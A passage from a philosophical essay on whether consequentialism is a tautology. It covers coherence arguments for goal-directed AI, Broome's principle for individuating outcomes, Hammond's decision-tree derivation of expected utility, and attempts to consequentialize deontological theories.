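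Nardo's posts belong to a literature on the safety of artificial agents, where the same construction has caused a long dispute. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it to criticise the claim that sufficiently intelligent systems must pursue goals. That claim rests on *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent will suffer avoidable losses unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Shah observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, such as one that assigns 1 to each action the agent would take after a given history and 0 to any other action. By this standard, even a robot that only twitches maximises utility, although it has no goal in any ordinary sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that these arguments do create some pressure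 towards pursuing goals. The latest reply is that if developers reward a system for later results, it will earn less reward if it likes trading in circles for its own sake, so training will tend to remove that preference. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about results, but it adds a premise about how people build them, and Shah's argument was that the conclusion needs such a premise.

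### Differences that justify a preference

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He was concerned with *transitivity*, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. In his example, a man called Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between staying at home and climbing, he climbs, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

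Maurice's preferences seem to run in a circle. He can reply that staying at home after refusing to climb is cowardly, while staying at home after refusing to go to Rome isn't. If these are different outcomes, there is no circle. But if people can draw distinctions like this whenever they need to, nobody can ever violate the requirement of transitivity.

Broome answered that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the cowardice gives Maurice a reason to prefer one way of staying at home, his preferences are consistent. Otherwise, the two count as the same outcome and he is irrational.

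Broome's principle gives the same-outcome test some content again. Suppose a shopper always takes the left-hand one of two identical tins, even when both are equally easy to reach. A tin's position gives her no reason to prefer it, so under the principle both tins lead to the same outcome, and her rule fails the test. Her rule would pass if the outcome included which tin she took, but the principle rules out that distinction.

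Mara's scruple is harder to exclude. Most people think it is rational to prefer earning £100 honestly to earning it by deceit. If they are right, Broome's principle *requires* us to record the lie, and her no-lying rule passes. The principle removes arbitrary distinctions but keeps the morally important ones, which are the ones deontologists care about. It keeps the test from being trivial, but it doesn't help us tell a consequentialist from a deontologist, which Broome did not design it to do.

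It also requires us to know which preferences are rational before we can describe the outcomes. Followers of David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot condemn a preference, may say that getting the left-hand tin is a different outcome if the shopper cares which tin she gets. On their view, the principle excludes nothing. Broome recognised this and argued against them that a Humean who lets people distinguish outcomes however they like cannot criticise anyone for violating transitivity.

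Deontologists object, on different grounds, that the wrongness of lying gives Mara a reason not to lie but doesn't obviously give her a reason to prefer one outcome over another. She could think that one more harmless lie makes the world no worse and still think that she must not tell it. If so, Broome's principle might require us to leave the lie out of the consequences, and her rule would fail the test after all. Whether Mara counts as a consequentialist would then depend on a dispute in moral philosophy that the formal definition was supposed to avoid.

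Fine distinctions between outcomes can also produce preferences that no choice could reveal. Maurice can never choose between staying at home after refusing the Alps and staying at home after refusing Rome, because each option is available only after a different offer. We could still ask him which he prefers.

An observer might instead decide what to track before looking at the agent's choices. Nardo favours outcomes that we can identify by inspecting the environment, without knowing what the agent wants. This excludes the label "permitted", which nobody can apply without knowing the decision rule. The lie can still be tracked, since anyone who overhears the sale can record it. Nardo gives the agent's entire physical future as one example of an objective outcome, and if we tracked that, hardly any two acts would lead to the same outcome.

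So the observer still has to choose how much detail to include, and different choices may suit different questions. But she has to keep the same level of detail throughout a comparison. If two agents count as consequentialists when we track only their payoffs, we also have to track only payoffs when we ask whether the pair is consequentialist.

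## Consequentialism in decision trees

Long before Nardo's posts, decision theorists used "consequentialism" as a technical term for a condition much more demanding than the same-outcome test. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, the economist Peter Hammond (1988) used this condition and a few other assumptions to derive expected utility maximisation, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond thought people could resolve much of the controversy over principles of rationality by working out what follows from the "almost unquestioned" idea that acts are valued by their consequences.

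### Trees and feasible outcomes

A *decision tree* represents a problem that unfolds in stages. At a *decision node* the agent chooses one of several branches. At a *chance node* a random event with known probabilities determines the branch. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A task, in the sense used so far, is a tree with one decision node and no chance nodes. Hammond replaces the decision rule with a *behaviour norm*, which specifies, for each decision node of every tree, a non-empty set of branches that the agent may take.

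Hammond's *Rationality in Economics* gives the example of a teenager deciding whether to start smoking. If she starts, she will later have to choose between stopping after a few years and smoking for life. She now thinks a few years of smoking would be best, never smoking second best and smoking for life worst, but once addicted she will prefer to carry on. If she ignores this change, she starts and ends up smoking for life. If she foresees it, she never starts. If she could commit now to one of the three outcomes, as Odysseus committed himself by having his crew tie him to the mast, she would smoke for a few years and then stop.

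The tree and the single choice make the same outcomes feasible, but the teenager reaches a different outcome in each. Hammond's condition forbids this. Let F(T) be the set of outcomes that the agent could reach in the tree T by following some plan, and let Φ(T) be the set that she may reach if she follows her norm at every node. As Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, states the condition, a norm is consequentialist if, for any two trees,

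F(T) = F(T′) implies Φ(T) = Φ(T′).

If a tree contains chance nodes, the members of these sets are *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes.

Hammond's condition is context-independence with trees in place of tasks. Like a quantifier, it concerns only the outcomes that the agent may reach, so it does not quite imply the same-outcome test. Suppose Mara always takes the most money but chooses the honest way whenever two ways pay the same. In any tree without chance nodes, she ends with the largest feasible sum and so satisfies Hammond's condition. She still fails the same-outcome test in the long-lesson task, because she may tutor but may not hide the crack, though both pay the same.

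Hammond adds two assumptions. The first, *unrestricted domain*, is that the norm covers every logically possible finite tree whose outcomes come from a given set. The second, *consistency in continuation subtrees*, is that the norm prescribes the same behaviour in the part of a tree that starts at a given node, whether we treat that part as a piece of the larger tree or as a new problem. Hammond calls this second assumption almost tautological, since an agent who has reached a node faces only what lies ahead of it. Even the teenager who ignores her future addiction satisfies it, because she carries on smoking at the second node in either case. Her behaviour is inconsistent only with her earlier plan.

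### How the assumptions produce a ranking

Consistency greatly restricts the choice rules that context-independence allows. The diner who orders the second most expensive wine is context-independent, and she chooses the £20 wine from a menu of £10, £20 and £30. Now suppose the waiter first offers her the £30 wine and, if she declines, offers her the other two. All three wines are still feasible, so Hammond's condition requires her to end up with the £20 wine. But if she declines the first offer, consistency requires her to choose as she would from a menu of only £10 and £20, where she orders the £10 wine. She therefore cannot satisfy both requirements.

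Hammond's general proof uses two-stage trees like this one. Let C(F) be the set of outcomes that the agent may reach when the feasible set is F. Suppose a is in C(F) and b is another member of F. Consider a tree whose first node offers every outcome in F except a and b, plus a branch to a second node that offers a and b. The feasible set of this tree is F, so the agent may reach a, which she can do only by taking it at the second node. By consistency, a is in C({a, b}). If b is also in C({a, b}), she may take b at the second node, so b is in C(F).

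Now say that a is *at least as good as* b if a is in C({a, b}). This relation is complete, meaning that it ranks any two outcomes, because the agent must be able to take at least one of them. It is also transitive. Suppose that a is at least as good as b, b is at least as good as c, and all three are feasible. If she may end up with c, she may also end up with b, and if she may end up with b, she may also end up with a. She must be able to end up with at least one of the three, so a is in C({a, b, c}), and by the first step a is at least as good as c. The same two steps show that C(F) always contains exactly the best members of F. An agent who meets the three assumptions therefore maximises a fixed ranking, which is the narrowest class of rules distinguished earlier.

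The result excludes agents who cannot rank all their options. The earlier agent, who prefers A to B but cannot rank C against either, is an example. A decision tree might offer her A first and then, if she declines it, a choice between B and C. Once A is gone, no available option is better than B, so she may take B, although she would never take it if all three were offered together. She could avoid this by remembering that she had declined A. Hammond objects that we would then have to ask what else she had declined before the tree began, and the tree might no longer describe her problem adequately. Levi is one of the few decision theorists Hammond names as rejecting a complete ranking.

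However, the assumptions are compatible with any ranking. Hammond says that an agent who maximises a very unreasonable ranking is still consequentialist, even if she seems clearly irrational.

### The independence axiom and expected utility

Adding chance nodes produces a further restriction, the *independence axiom*. If someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, she must also prefer a mixture of A and a third lottery C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.

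Suppose Mara prefers £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000. Now suppose she has a one-in-four chance of winning a draw that lets her choose between these, and otherwise gets nothing. If she has to decide before the draw, her options are a 25% chance of £3,000 and a 20% chance of £4,000. Independence requires her to prefer the 25% chance of £3,000, because the draw adds the same three-in-four chance of nothing to each option. Many people would choose the 20% chance of £4,000, and Hammond acknowledges that the economist Maurice Allais and many others have found in experiments that people systematically depart from expected utility.

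To derive the axiom in this case, put the draw at the start of a tree. If Mara wins, she reaches a decision node where she can take £3,000 or the 80% chance of £4,000. By consistency, she must choose as she would if this were the whole problem, so she takes the £3,000. In the tree as a whole she therefore has a 25% chance of £3,000. But the tree makes feasible the same two lotteries as the choice before the draw, so by Hammond's condition she must choose the 25% chance of £3,000 there too. In general, for any lotteries λ, μ and ν and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1,

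αλ + (1 − α)ν is at least as good as αμ + (1 − α)ν exactly when λ is at least as good as μ.

The restriction on α is needed because α = 0 would make both mixtures equal to ν. Since ν is as good as itself, λ would then have to be as good as μ for any λ and μ, so the agent would be indifferent between all lotteries. Hammond avoids this absurd result by removing zero-probability branches from the trees.

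An agent can satisfy all the requirements so far without maximising expected utility. Suppose a patient always chooses the treatment with the higher chance of full recovery, and considers the chance of partial recovery only to break ties. She would accept a much greater risk of death for a one-in-a-billion improvement in her chance of full recovery. No assignment of utilities fits her choices, because if partial recovery is worth more than death, a large enough gain in its probability must outweigh a tiny loss in the probability of full recovery.

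Hammond excludes such agents with a fourth assumption, *continuity*. If a branch remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach particular positive values, it must also be acceptable at those values. Suppose one treatment offers the patient an even chance of full or partial recovery, and another offers a slightly better than even chance of full recovery but otherwise kills her. She chooses the second treatment however small its advantage, but switches to the first when the advantage disappears, which violates continuity.

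If continuity is also assumed, a theorem that I. N. Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953 shows that every outcome can be given a utility, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent always maximises expected utility. Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) keeps the central result and presents the assumptions as a way of avoiding outcomes that an agent could have predicted she would regret.

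### A mother with one treat

The best-known counterexample to this reasoning comes from Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. It builds on Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which adds up expected utilities regardless of how they are distributed. A mother has one indivisible treat to give to either her daughter or her son. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than give it to either outright, because a coin flip is fair.

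If the outcome includes only who gets the treat, her preference for the flip violates independence. She values the two outcomes equally, so a lottery between them has the same expected utility as either one.

Suppose she flips the coin and the daughter wins. The son points out that his mother prefers flipping to giving the treat away outright, and that she still has the coin. Because the remaining choice offers the same possibilities as the original one, consistency requires her to treat it as new and flip again, and to keep flipping each time the daughter wins, for as long as the tree offers another flip. The mother refuses, because her son has already had his chance.

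The assumptions cause trouble even if she can flip only once. If choosing between the children after the flip were a new problem, she could give the treat to either. So she may give it to the daughter whether the coin lands heads or tails. That plan amounts to giving the daughter the treat outright, which she rejects when a fair draw is available. The draw can matter only if her choice afterwards depends on its result.

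In Hammond's system, the mother violates consistency, but not the condition he calls consequentialism. She can still judge whole trees by the lotteries they make feasible, but she does not treat a subtree as a new problem. Machina and many later economists use "consequentialism" to mean treating each subtree as a new problem, regardless of the past, so in their terminology she is not a consequentialist.

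Whether she is irrational depends on why rationality should require consistency. The economist Itzhak Gilboa suggests that behaviour is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. Hammond discusses this proposal but prefers to ask which consequences she would regret, rather than which axioms. By Gilboa's standard, a mother who understands the theorem and still refuses to flip again has done nothing irrational. Hammond's worry about options passed up earlier also applies to her. If this afternoon's draw matters, last week's might too, and we would have to decide how much family history to include.

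### Adding the draw to the outcome

One reply on Hammond's behalf is that the mother's example describes the outcomes too coarsely. The daughter's getting the treat after a fair draw is a different outcome from her getting it because her mother chose her. Hammond provides for this in a remark about resolutions. An earlier decision carries no force at a later node unless it is ethically relevant, and if it is, the outcomes should include the resolution and whether the agent kept it. For example, the mother might have these utilities:

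| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| The first draw settles who gets the treat | 1 |
| She gives the treat away without a draw | 0 |
| She holds a draw and then ignores the result | −1 |

Flipping the coin and accepting the result gives her 1, which is better than giving the treat away at once. After the flip, accepting the result still gives her 1, and flipping again gives her −1 whoever wins the second time. She now maximises expected utility and refuses her son's request.

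If we record both who got the treat and how, this reply makes Hammond's proof harder to apply. The proof requires, for any two outcomes, a tree in which the agent chooses directly between them. But the mother can never choose between "the daughter wins the only draw and gets the treat" and "the son wins the only draw and gets the treat", because by the time she could bring about either, one child has already lost. Maurice's two ways of staying at home raised a similar difficulty. We could include such a choice in the domain, but then we would be asking what she would do in a situation that cannot arise. If we exclude it, we need another argument that she has a complete ranking.

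Critics can also object that the theorem has no force if we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone violates its assumptions. If each outcome recorded the whole tree, as the diner's outcomes recorded the whole menu, separate problems would have no outcomes in common, and Hammond's condition could not be used to compare choices between them.

Hammond accepts the premise. Sen held that some deontological judgements would remain outside even a very broad conception of consequences, and Hammond answers that we can include them by expanding the set of consequences further. He grants that this makes consequentialism a tautology, as the philosopher Bernard Williams had recognised, but says it acquires meaning once we specify a set of consequences. He would rather people debated which consequences are ethically relevant. This defence works only if the set stays fixed. If we choose the set after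 seeing what the agent does, we can choose one that makes her count as consequentialist, and the theorem then doesn't constrain how she ought to choose.

Suppose we decide how we will describe outcomes before watching anyone choose. A mother tells us that she cares only about respecting fair draws, not about which child gets the treat, so we record only whether she accepts the first draw. If she always accepts it, she satisfies Hammond's condition. If she flips again when her son loses but never when her daughter does, she fails it, because the same two outcomes, accepting the draw or ignoring it, are feasible in both cases and she chooses differently. We could make her pass by also recording which child won, but she told us that this did not matter to her.

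## Whether every moral theory can be put in consequentialist form

Moral philosophers also redescribe outcomes, but to reproduce a theory's verdicts rather than a person's choices. To *consequentialize* a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes such that an act is right by the theory exactly when no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. The consequentialist theory that uses this ranking is called the *counterpart*. In every possible situation, it must give the same *deontic verdicts* as the original, meaning the same judgements about which acts are permitted, forbidden or required.

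If philosophers can always do this, there is a second argument that consequentialism is a tautology:

1. Every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same deontic verdicts.
2. If two theories have the same deontic verdicts, they are the same theory in different notation.

It follows that every plausible moral theory is consequentialist, so calling one consequentialist doesn't distinguish it from the others. The philosopher James Dreier defends both premises and calls premise 1 the *Extensional Equivalence Thesis*. He states it as "each plausible moral view has a consequentialist extensional equivalent" (quoted in Baumann, *Going Algorithmic*). Premise 2 depends on what a moral theory is, which is a separate question. Premise 1 claims that certain rankings exist, so we can test it by trying to build them.

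### A ban on lying

In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore gives a method for putting a moral theory in consequentialist form. Any factor relevant to whether an act is right under the original theory becomes relevant to how the act's outcome ranks. If the theory forbids lying, outcomes that contain lies rank lower.

This requires the lie to be part of the outcome. Baumann describes an early attempt by Oldenquist, who argued in 1966 that lying is a causal consequence of speaking in a certain way. Baumann objects that this redefines the word "consequence". Dreier more simply calls the fact that Mara has told a lie a *constitutive* consequence of her lying, although the lying did not cause it. Outcomes then include everything that would be true if the agent performed the act.

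Suppose the theory is that one must never lie and must otherwise do as much good as possible. Since the ban is absolute, no amount of good can compensate for a lie. We therefore rank outcomes by the number of lies people tell, fewest first, and use other goods only to break ties. This works in the bicycle example, where Mara must not hide the crack however much she would earn.

Suppose Mara runs a market stall and can stop five other sellers from lying only by telling a lie herself. The ranking requires her to lie because fewer lies would then be told, but the ban forbids it.

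Counting one lie by Mara as worse than five by other people doesn't solve the problem, because everyone shares this ranking. If Omar, at the next stall, could stop Mara from telling five lies by telling one himself, the ranking would require him to lie, but the ban forbids his lie too. Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, gives a case that defeats every fix of this kind. Mary will commit a murder if John doesn't, and John will if Mary doesn't, so the only two outcomes are that Mary murders or that John does. If one outcome ranks higher, the person who murders in it ought to murder. If they tie, neither has to refrain. A constraint against murder requires both to refrain, so no shared ranking reproduces it, whatever we think makes outcomes good.

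Consequentializers usually respond by giving each agent her own ranking. Mara's ranking starts with the number of lies that *Mara* tells, and Omar's with the number that Omar tells. Mara should then prefer five lies by the other sellers to one of her own. As Sachs (2008) explains in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, Portmore takes a higher ranking to mean that she has better reasons to prefer that outcome. It doesn't mean that honesty is good *for* her, since she may lose money and friends by being honest.

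The drawback is that a consequentialist can no longer say that everyone may always bring about the single best outcome, only that each of us may bring about what is best relative to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Schroeder objects that nobody has any grasp of what it is for an outcome to be best relative to someone before doing moral theory. Dreier finds the idea familiar enough, since it is fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the reverse.

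Even this ranking fails if one lie today would prevent Mara from telling five next year, just as the surgeon's lifetime aim failed when she could prevent her own later killings. So we must also make the ranking relative to the time, starting with the lies Mara tells today.

| Mara's situation | Fewest lies by anyone | Fewest lies by Mara | Fewest lies by Mara today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie would earn her more money | Don't lie | Don't lie | Don't lie |
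| One lie would prevent five by other people | Lie | Don't lie | Don't lie |
| One lie today would prevent five of hers next year | Lie | Lie | Don't lie |

Only the last column agrees with the ban throughout, but it requires a ranking that changes over time. Next year, Mara's ranking will give first priority to avoiding the lies she tells that year, so she will wish that she had lied today. The preferences of Hammond's teenager also changed, but that was because addiction had changed her, whereas Mara's ranking changes only because the date does.

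### Brown's three conditions

The recipe can therefore handle constraints, if we accept its drawback. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) asked which theories no ranking could reproduce. In his model, the outcome of an act is a *possible world*, a complete way things might be, including the act itself. Every theory therefore passes the same-outcome test, but Brown's definition of consequentialism is much stricter than that test.

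A choice situation consists of an agent i and a finite, non-empty set A of worlds that she could bring about. A moral theory is a function R, where R_i(A) is the set of worlds in A that it would be right for i to bring about. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of all worlds such that, in every situation, R_i(A) contains exactly the highest-ranked members of A. Brown proves that this holds if and only if R meets three conditions:

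- *Agent neutrality*: R_i(A) = R_j(A) for any agents i and j.
- *No moral dilemmas*: R_i(A) is never empty.
- *Dominance*: if x and y are both available in A and in B, and x is right but y wrong for i in A, then y is also wrong for i in B.

Like Hammond's proof, Brown's builds the ranking from choices between pairs: a is at least as good as b if a is right when they are the only alternatives. The second condition ensures that this relation ranks any two worlds. The relation is also transitive. Suppose that a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, but a is not at least as good as c. Then only c is right in the choice between a and c, so by dominance a is wrong when all three are available. If b were right there, dominance would make a wrong in the choice between a and b, but we assumed a was right in that choice. So b is wrong too. If c were right, dominance would likewise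 make b wrong in the choice between b and c, again contrary to assumption. So none of the three is right, which contradicts the second condition.

The ban on lying is not agent-neutral. If Mara and Omar each had to choose between a world where only Mara lies and one where only Omar lies, the ban would require Mara to choose the world where Omar lies and Omar to choose the world where Mara lies. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can fail the second condition, because someone may be in a situation where every option violates at least one of them.

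Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a satisficing version of utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the available totals are 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold falls to 80, so 80 becomes right although 100 is still available. The diner who orders the second most expensive wine also violates dominance, because she rejects the £10 wine when there is one at £30 and orders it when there isn't.

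Brown concludes that consequentialism is not a tautology, even if we define "the good" as the thing we ought to maximise. "The thing we ought to maximise ought to be maximised" is true only if exactly one such thing exists, although it sounds empty. He compares it with the eighteenth-century theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Chemists refuted that theory by discovering that there was no such substance, even though "The substance that burning releases is released by burning" sounds just as empty.

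### One ranking for each agent

If every agent may have her own ranking, agent neutrality is no longer necessary. Brown's proof constructs the ranking from one agent's verdicts and uses agent neutrality only to extend it to everyone else. So any theory that satisfies the other two conditions gives each agent exactly one ranking to maximise. We can likewise treat Mara today and Mara next year as separate agents, each with her own ranking.

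Brown considers agent-relative rankings but does not think they help. He represents them by a single ordering of pairs, each made up of a world and an agent. This ordering compares Mara's position in one world with Omar's in another, but nobody has to choose between being Mara and being Omar, so we can change these comparisons without changing any verdict. A theory that maximises one ordering therefore maximises many, while Brown's definition requires exactly one.

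A consequentializer can avoid the problem by leaving out comparisons between agents. Brown thinks each of us would then have a different thing to maximise, instead of a single thing called the good. That is a fair description, but it counts against premise 1 only if consequentialism requires a shared good. Anyone who classifies ethical egoism as consequentialist must reject that requirement.

Brown also mentions that we could keep a shared ranking by considering only realistic choices. His model lets any agent face any set of worlds, which he admits is unrealistic, since nobody could choose never to have existed. With only realistic choices, Mara and Omar might never face the same worlds, and agent neutrality would exclude nothing. Nair's case makes this look doubtful as a general solution, because Mary and John do seem to face the same two outcomes.

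### Moral dilemmas

Agent-relative rankings don't help to put a theory in consequentialist form if it allows dilemmas. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* (2020) borrows an example from Peter Vallentyne in which David has promised to phone both his wife and a friend at exactly five o'clock. On some theories, everything David can do is wrong, which is a *prohibition dilemma*. On others, he must make each call even though he can't make both, which is an *obligation dilemma*. Brown's model can't express obligation dilemmas because it records only which options are right.

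Dreier responds that theories with prohibition dilemmas are implausible, so premise 1 doesn't have to cover them. Martin Peterson instead suggests a cyclic ranking. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, each option ranks below another, so all three are wrong. But this ranking isn't transitive, so Brown would deny that "outranks" means "better".

One could also leave some outcomes unranked. If neither of David's calls is at least as good as the other, perhaps neither is right. Brown objects that an option is among the best if nothing is better than it. Suppose someone promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. If you can't say whether Stonehenge is more or less impressive, you can't complain that he broke his promise. A finite set of options always includes one that no other option is better than, so on this reading of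 "best" at least one option is always permissible.

Suikkanen is more generous about what counts as consequentialism. He requires only that verdicts be a function of how the options rank, which need not be the rule that the top-ranked ones are right. He finds five ways to produce dilemmas:

| Change to the theory | Why both of David's calls are wrong | Where the verdicts go astray |
|---|---|---|
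| Leave some outcomes unranked, and permit only options that rank at least as high as every other | Neither call ranks at least as high as the other | You promised to meet a friend, but a demon will cause her 20 years of agony if you do. Breaking the promise is wrong too |
| Permit only options with good enough outcomes | Neither outcome is good enough | Releasing a button breaks Timothy's arm, and holding it kills five billion people. Both are wrong |
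| Use two rankings, and permit only options that come top of both | One call is best relative to his wife, the other relative to his friend | Buying either of two brands of soap is wrong, because each maker does better if you buy its own |
| Let the ranking depend on what the agent actually does | Whichever call he makes, the other outcome ranks higher | If the ranking follows the preferences of people who actually exist, David's case is not a dilemma, since neither call affects who exists |
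| Count some impossible acts as options | Making both calls at once would be better | Something impossible would nearly always be better, so nearly everything is wrong |

We can correct the verdicts by adjusting the assumptions. For example, we might say that promises and harms are incomparable only when they are fairly evenly matched, which would exclude the demon. Suikkanen objects that our only reason to draw the line in a particular place is that it gives the dilemmas we wanted. He concludes that the Extensional Equivalence Thesis survives, but that consequentializing cannot confirm our intuitions about which situations are dilemmas. This seems right, since premise 1 is only the claim that a suitable theory exists, not that anyone has independent grounds for believing it.

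### Options and acts beyond duty

Dominance poses a problem for a much more common moral view. Most people think we often have an *option*, meaning that we may do what is best overall but don't have to. Nair observes that options conflict with less of consequentialism than constraints do. They are compatible with the claim that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible, and conflict only with the claim that it is always obligatory.

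In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are in pain and have two tablets. You need both because you have built up a tolerance, but two strangers in similar pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away would be better overall, but most people think you may keep them. A theory that Portmore calls *Schefflerian utilitarianism* allows this by using two rankings. One counts only the good of others, and the other counts everybody's good but multiplies yours by ten. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 0 and 10, while giving them away scores 2 and 2, so you may do either. The multiplier of ten is arbitrary, and Portmore has since developed more complicated versions.

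No single ranking can give all of this theory's verdicts, even one made specially for you, so we can't replace the two rankings with one on which the two acts tie. Suppose you could also keep both tablets and offer a stranger a mint, worth 0.1. That option scores 0.1 and 10.1, which beats merely keeping the tablets on both rankings, so merely keeping them is now wrong. Giving them away is still right. By dominance, merely keeping them would then have to be wrong even without the mint, but the theory permits it in that case.

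A second ranking also allows for *supererogatory* acts, which go beyond what duty requires. Under a single ranking, all the permissible acts tie for first place, so none can be morally better than another. Portmore (2003) argues in *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation* that an agent may either look after her own interests or sacrifice them when looking after them is morally worse but better from her position, all things considered. Giving the tablets away would then be morally better than keeping them, though both would be permissible.

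Another solution is to let the ranking change with the set of alternatives. In Brown's satisficing case, 100 would rank above 80 when 120 is available, but tie with 80 when 60 replaces 120. This works for every theory without dilemmas, because in each situation we can rank the right acts joint first and the wrong ones below them. But as with recording the whole menu in the diner's outcomes, we can't infer from how two outcomes rank in one situation how they rank in another.

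### Acting for the right reasons

The verdicts discussed so far apply to what someone does, whatever her reasons. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that this leaves out verdicts that are central to Kantian and Aristotelian ethics. A gangster who pays for his coffee because there is a security camera does what a just person would do, but he does not act justly in Aristotle's sense, which requires choosing the act for its own sake and from a settled character. Kant likewise distinguishes a shopkeeper who acts in accordance with duty out of self-interest from one who acts *from* duty.

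Hurley uses a comparison to knowledge to answer the objection that these judgements assess the agent's character and not the act. On the traditional account, someone who believes something true for bad reasons doesn't know it. When we say she doesn't know it, we are assessing her belief, not just her character. He thinks Kantians and Aristotelians assess actions in the same way as we assess her belief. Scholars disagree about whether Kant held this view, but Hurley only needs it to be a plausible interpretation.

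If he is right, the counterpart doesn't match the original theory when outcomes include only what people do, because it gives the gangster's payment and the just person's the same verdict. When outcomes also include why people act, the verdicts match, but the best outcome is then just the one in which the agent does the right act for the right reasons. Hurley considers this the original theory under another description, with no substantive consequentialism in it.

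The argument is less damaging to premise 1 than it first appears, because Hurley grants that the verdicts match once reasons are included in the outcome. His remaining objection, that the ranking adds nothing of its own, bears more on premise 2. But including reasons creates a difficulty he does not discuss. The gangster probably can't decide, at the counter, to pay out of a sense of justice. If he can't, that outcome is not available to him, and paying out of fear may be the best he can do. A theory that permits the best available act would then permit his payment without reservation, although on Hurley's account he still fails to act as he should. To match Hurley's verdict, the theory would have to count acts the gangster can't perform among his options, as Suikkanen's last method does.

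### What the first premise requires

Suppose each agent has one ranking of outcomes at each time, and her right acts are those with the highest-ranked outcomes. A theory then has a consequentialist counterpart exactly when its verdicts for each agent at each time satisfy dominance and always leave her at least one right act. The ban on lying has a counterpart if people can always stay silent. It would have none if someone had to choose between two lies, because the ban would forbid both and any ranking would permit at least one.

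Ordinary morality does not qualify, because it includes options. Defenders of premise 1 must let verdicts depend on several rankings, let the ranking vary with the alternatives, or deny that a theory with options is plausible. The last would be hard to defend. Dreier can exclude dilemmas because many philosophers doubt on other grounds that they exist, but few think that we must always give our tablets away. And if "plausible" excluded every theory without a counterpart, premise 1 would be true by definition. If rankings may vary with the agent, the time and the alternatives, the premise needs only the further assumption that something is permissible in every situation.

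## Whether the same verdicts make the same theory

Suppose the recipe has worked, and two stallholders, Mara and Omar, hold a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart. Mara accepts the ban on lying. Omar thinks each person should bring about the outcome that ranks highest for her, on a ranking that gives first priority to avoiding her own lies today. Their theories permit and forbid the same acts in every possible situation. Premise 2 treats theories with the same deontic verdicts as one theory in different notation, so it implies that Mara and Omar have nothing to argue about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such theories to reports that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and at 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

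### The case for a difference in notation

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), S. Andrew Schroeder quotes Dreier's version of premise 2: "nothing but [deontic] extension matters in a moral view". A theory's deontic extension is the full set of its verdicts. The claim looks implausible because moral theories also try to explain why acts are right or wrong, and Mara and Omar give different explanations.

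Dreier starts from a case where the difference in explanation does seem verbal. John Rawls held that producing equality helps to make an act right, but that equality doesn't make the outcome good. Someone else might hold that equality makes the outcome good, and that this helps to make the act right. The two could argue about whether to call equality "good", but equality counts in favour of the same acts in both theories. Dreier concludes that we should look at what each feature contributes to the verdicts and ignore the labels.

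To extend this to every theory, Dreier borrows an idea from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who doubted that we have any notion of a good state of affairs before we have a moral theory. He suspects that whatever notion we do have has too little content to be separated from the notion of what we should choose. If "the best outcome" just means "the outcome most worth choosing", every theory directs people to the best outcome.

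Jennie Louise drew a similar conclusion in 2004. She wrote that we are all under the "consequentialist umbrella", so the remaining question is whether value is agent-neutral or agent-relative. That question is about more than notation, because the two kinds of ranking give Mara different instructions when one lie by her would prevent five by other people. But S. Andrew Schroeder finds it unclear what argument Louise offers for putting everyone under the umbrella.

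Dreier's argument also works in the other direction. Suppose a Kantian thinks acts are right when they show proper respect for humanity. If we add the assumption that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, we get a Kantian theory with all of utilitarianism's verdicts. Dreier accepts that we can rewrite theories in deontological form too. So if premise 2 is true, "everyone is a consequentialist" is no more informative than "everyone is a deontologist", and the distinction is empty.

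### Three arguments for consequentializing

Philosophers who consequentialize do not all want to erase the distinction. S. Andrew Schroeder found that they offer three separate arguments, which their critics had often treated as one:

| Argument | Reason to consequentialize | Relation between a theory and its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | It reveals what the theory already was | They are the same theory |
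| Intuitive | It keeps the verdicts and adds an attractive structure | They differ, and the counterpart is more plausible |
| Pragmatic | It lets us use helpful tools | They may differ, and the counterpart may be false |

Dreier's assimilation argument and Portmore's intuitive argument can't both be right. Portmore thinks Mara would have a more plausible theory if she adopted Omar's, but if the two theories are the same, neither can be more plausible than the other. And if "best" means "most worth choosing", then "we may always bring about the best outcome" is true by definition, so it can't be a special attraction of consequentialism.

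The pragmatic argument is compatible with either view. Seth Lazar, for example, takes the verdicts that his deontological theory gives when the facts are certain, represents them as a ranking, and uses decision theory to extend them to cases where the facts are uncertain. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains why anything is wrong.

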